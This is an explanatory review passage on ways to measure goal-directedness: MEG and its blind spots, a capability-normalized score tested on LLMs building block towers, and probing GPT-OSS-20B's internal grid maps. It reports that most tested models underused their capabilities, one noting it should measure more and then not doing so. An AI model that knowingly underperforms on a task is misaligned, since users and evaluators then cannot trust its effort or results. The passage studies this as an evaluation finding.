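MEG describes behaviour only in the situations the agent actually encounters, so two almost identical policies can have very different scores, as MacDermott and colleagues point out. Suppose an agent first chooses between two corridors, then makes 20 two-way choices in the one it enters. In the first corridor, each choice is worth +1 or −1. In the second, the choices have no effect. Two agents would both choose correctly every time in the first corridor, and they differ only in which corridor they enter. The agent that enters the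 first has a MEG of 21 ln 2 = 14.6 nats. The other gets an expected utility of zero, the same as a random policy, so its MEG is zero.

A related problem is that the score can't distinguish a goal from something that always accompanies it. Suppose a lamp usually hangs over the cheese. One mouse goes to the cheese and the other goes to the lamp. Their MEG for cheese, in nats, depends on how often the two coincide:

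| Trials on which the lamp is over the cheese | Mouse that goes to the cheese | Mouse that goes to the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 90% | 0.693 | 0.368 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0 |

Moving the lamp distinguishes the two mice. Interventions like this can also expose accidental success. A clockwork toy that always turns left has a MEG of 0.693 nats if the cheese is always on the left, but it will still turn left if someone moves the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues suggest calculating MEG after such interventions but leave this to later work. They compare MEG with an earlier method by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, which defines agents as systems that adapt when the workings of their environment change. That method requires someone to label the variables that represent those workings, and it can give different answers for the same causal model with and without the labels.

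Interventions help only if the observer thinks of the right ones. If nobody suspects the lamp, nobody will move it.

### Using available capabilities

A low score can also come from a lack of ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues) tries to separate the two by measuring the agent's capabilities first. Its score is

(R − R_random) / (R_capable − R_random),

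where R is the agent's average reward, R_random is the average for random actions and R_capable is what the agent could achieve by making full use of its capabilities. For example, suppose an agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. If random pairs average 15 cm, the agent's towers average 16.5 cm and its measuring skill would allow 17 cm, it scores 1.5/2 = 0.75.

Everitt and his coauthors estimate R_capable by testing each part of the task separately. In the tower task, the blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement has a random error of about 10%, so an agent needs several measurements per block. The researchers first ask the model to estimate one block's height, and they record its errors. They then simulate an agent that makes errors of the same size and always stacks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. Other tasks involve dividing blocks into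 two towers of nearly equal height, building those towers despite random disturbances, or doing all of this with unknown heights.

The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs per setting and three to five blocks. Most models did not make full use of their capabilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and built a suboptimal pair of towers anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score, and their shortfalls may have been due to chance.

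Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation than when they faced the full task, so longer prompts were not the main reason for the drop. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its capabilities allowed. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model as well as the task. The researchers left out reasoning models because these often invented the environment's responses, so the results provide little evidence about current systems.

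The method measures only how fully a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Training may also have taught the model to keep its answers short, which could explain why it stopped measuring early. A model that scores 0.75 might then be fully pursuing a mixture of accuracy and brevity. The score also depends on the baseline, as MEG does. If random towers averaged 16 cm, the same model would score 0.5 instead of 0.75, but a score of 1 would not change.

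### Looking inside the agent

The MEG of the mouse with the unreliable nose depended on whether the observer took the cheese's location or its smell as the state. An observer who could find out what information an agent acts on would know which score to use. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tries to find this out for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model sees a whole grid as text and moves toward a goal one step at a time. The main tests used 300 grids, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with ten runs on each.

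Rotating or reflecting the grids, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change the model's performance, but adding objects that resembled goals did. When the model needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were toward the key. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. A score for reaching the goal square would count these detours only as errors.

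The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activations. A nonlinear probe was right about 70% of the time. Its accuracy reached 75.7% on 11 by 11 grids, where a linear probe was right 39.1% of the time. The nonlinear probe often labelled several neighbouring squares as the agent or the goal, but its top predictions were within two squares of the true positions on average, even on the largest grids.

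Next, they worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on its decoded map, and so were 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid. They conclude that many of the model's mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

The results for different obstacle densities make this explanation less convincing:

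| Obstacle density | Moves that were optimal on the real grid | Suboptimal moves that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 37.4% |

The decoded maps explain most of the model's mistakes where mistakes are rare, but only about a third of those in the mazes, where a third of all moves are wrong. Some agreement would occur by chance, because two of the four moves often lead toward the goal on a fairly open grid. The real grid also predicts the model's moves slightly better overall than the decoded maps do. The researchers attribute this to reducing a blurred map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the maps accounted for more moves, though this also makes a match easier.

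The activations also contain some information about later moves. A decoder predicted the model's next move correctly 66.5% of the time from activations recorded after the model had written out its reasoning, and 41.5% of the time from activations recorded before it. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time. For the next five moves, the decoder did better with activations from before the reasoning, getting all five correct 7.3% of the time, against about 0.1% for guessing.

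A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To check for this, the researchers replaced activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions the probes had read, did not change the model's choices. The choices changed only when activations were replaced in every layer, either at the text describing the grid or just before the model's answer. These experiments were preliminary and don't establish that the model chooses its moves using the maps that the probes decode.
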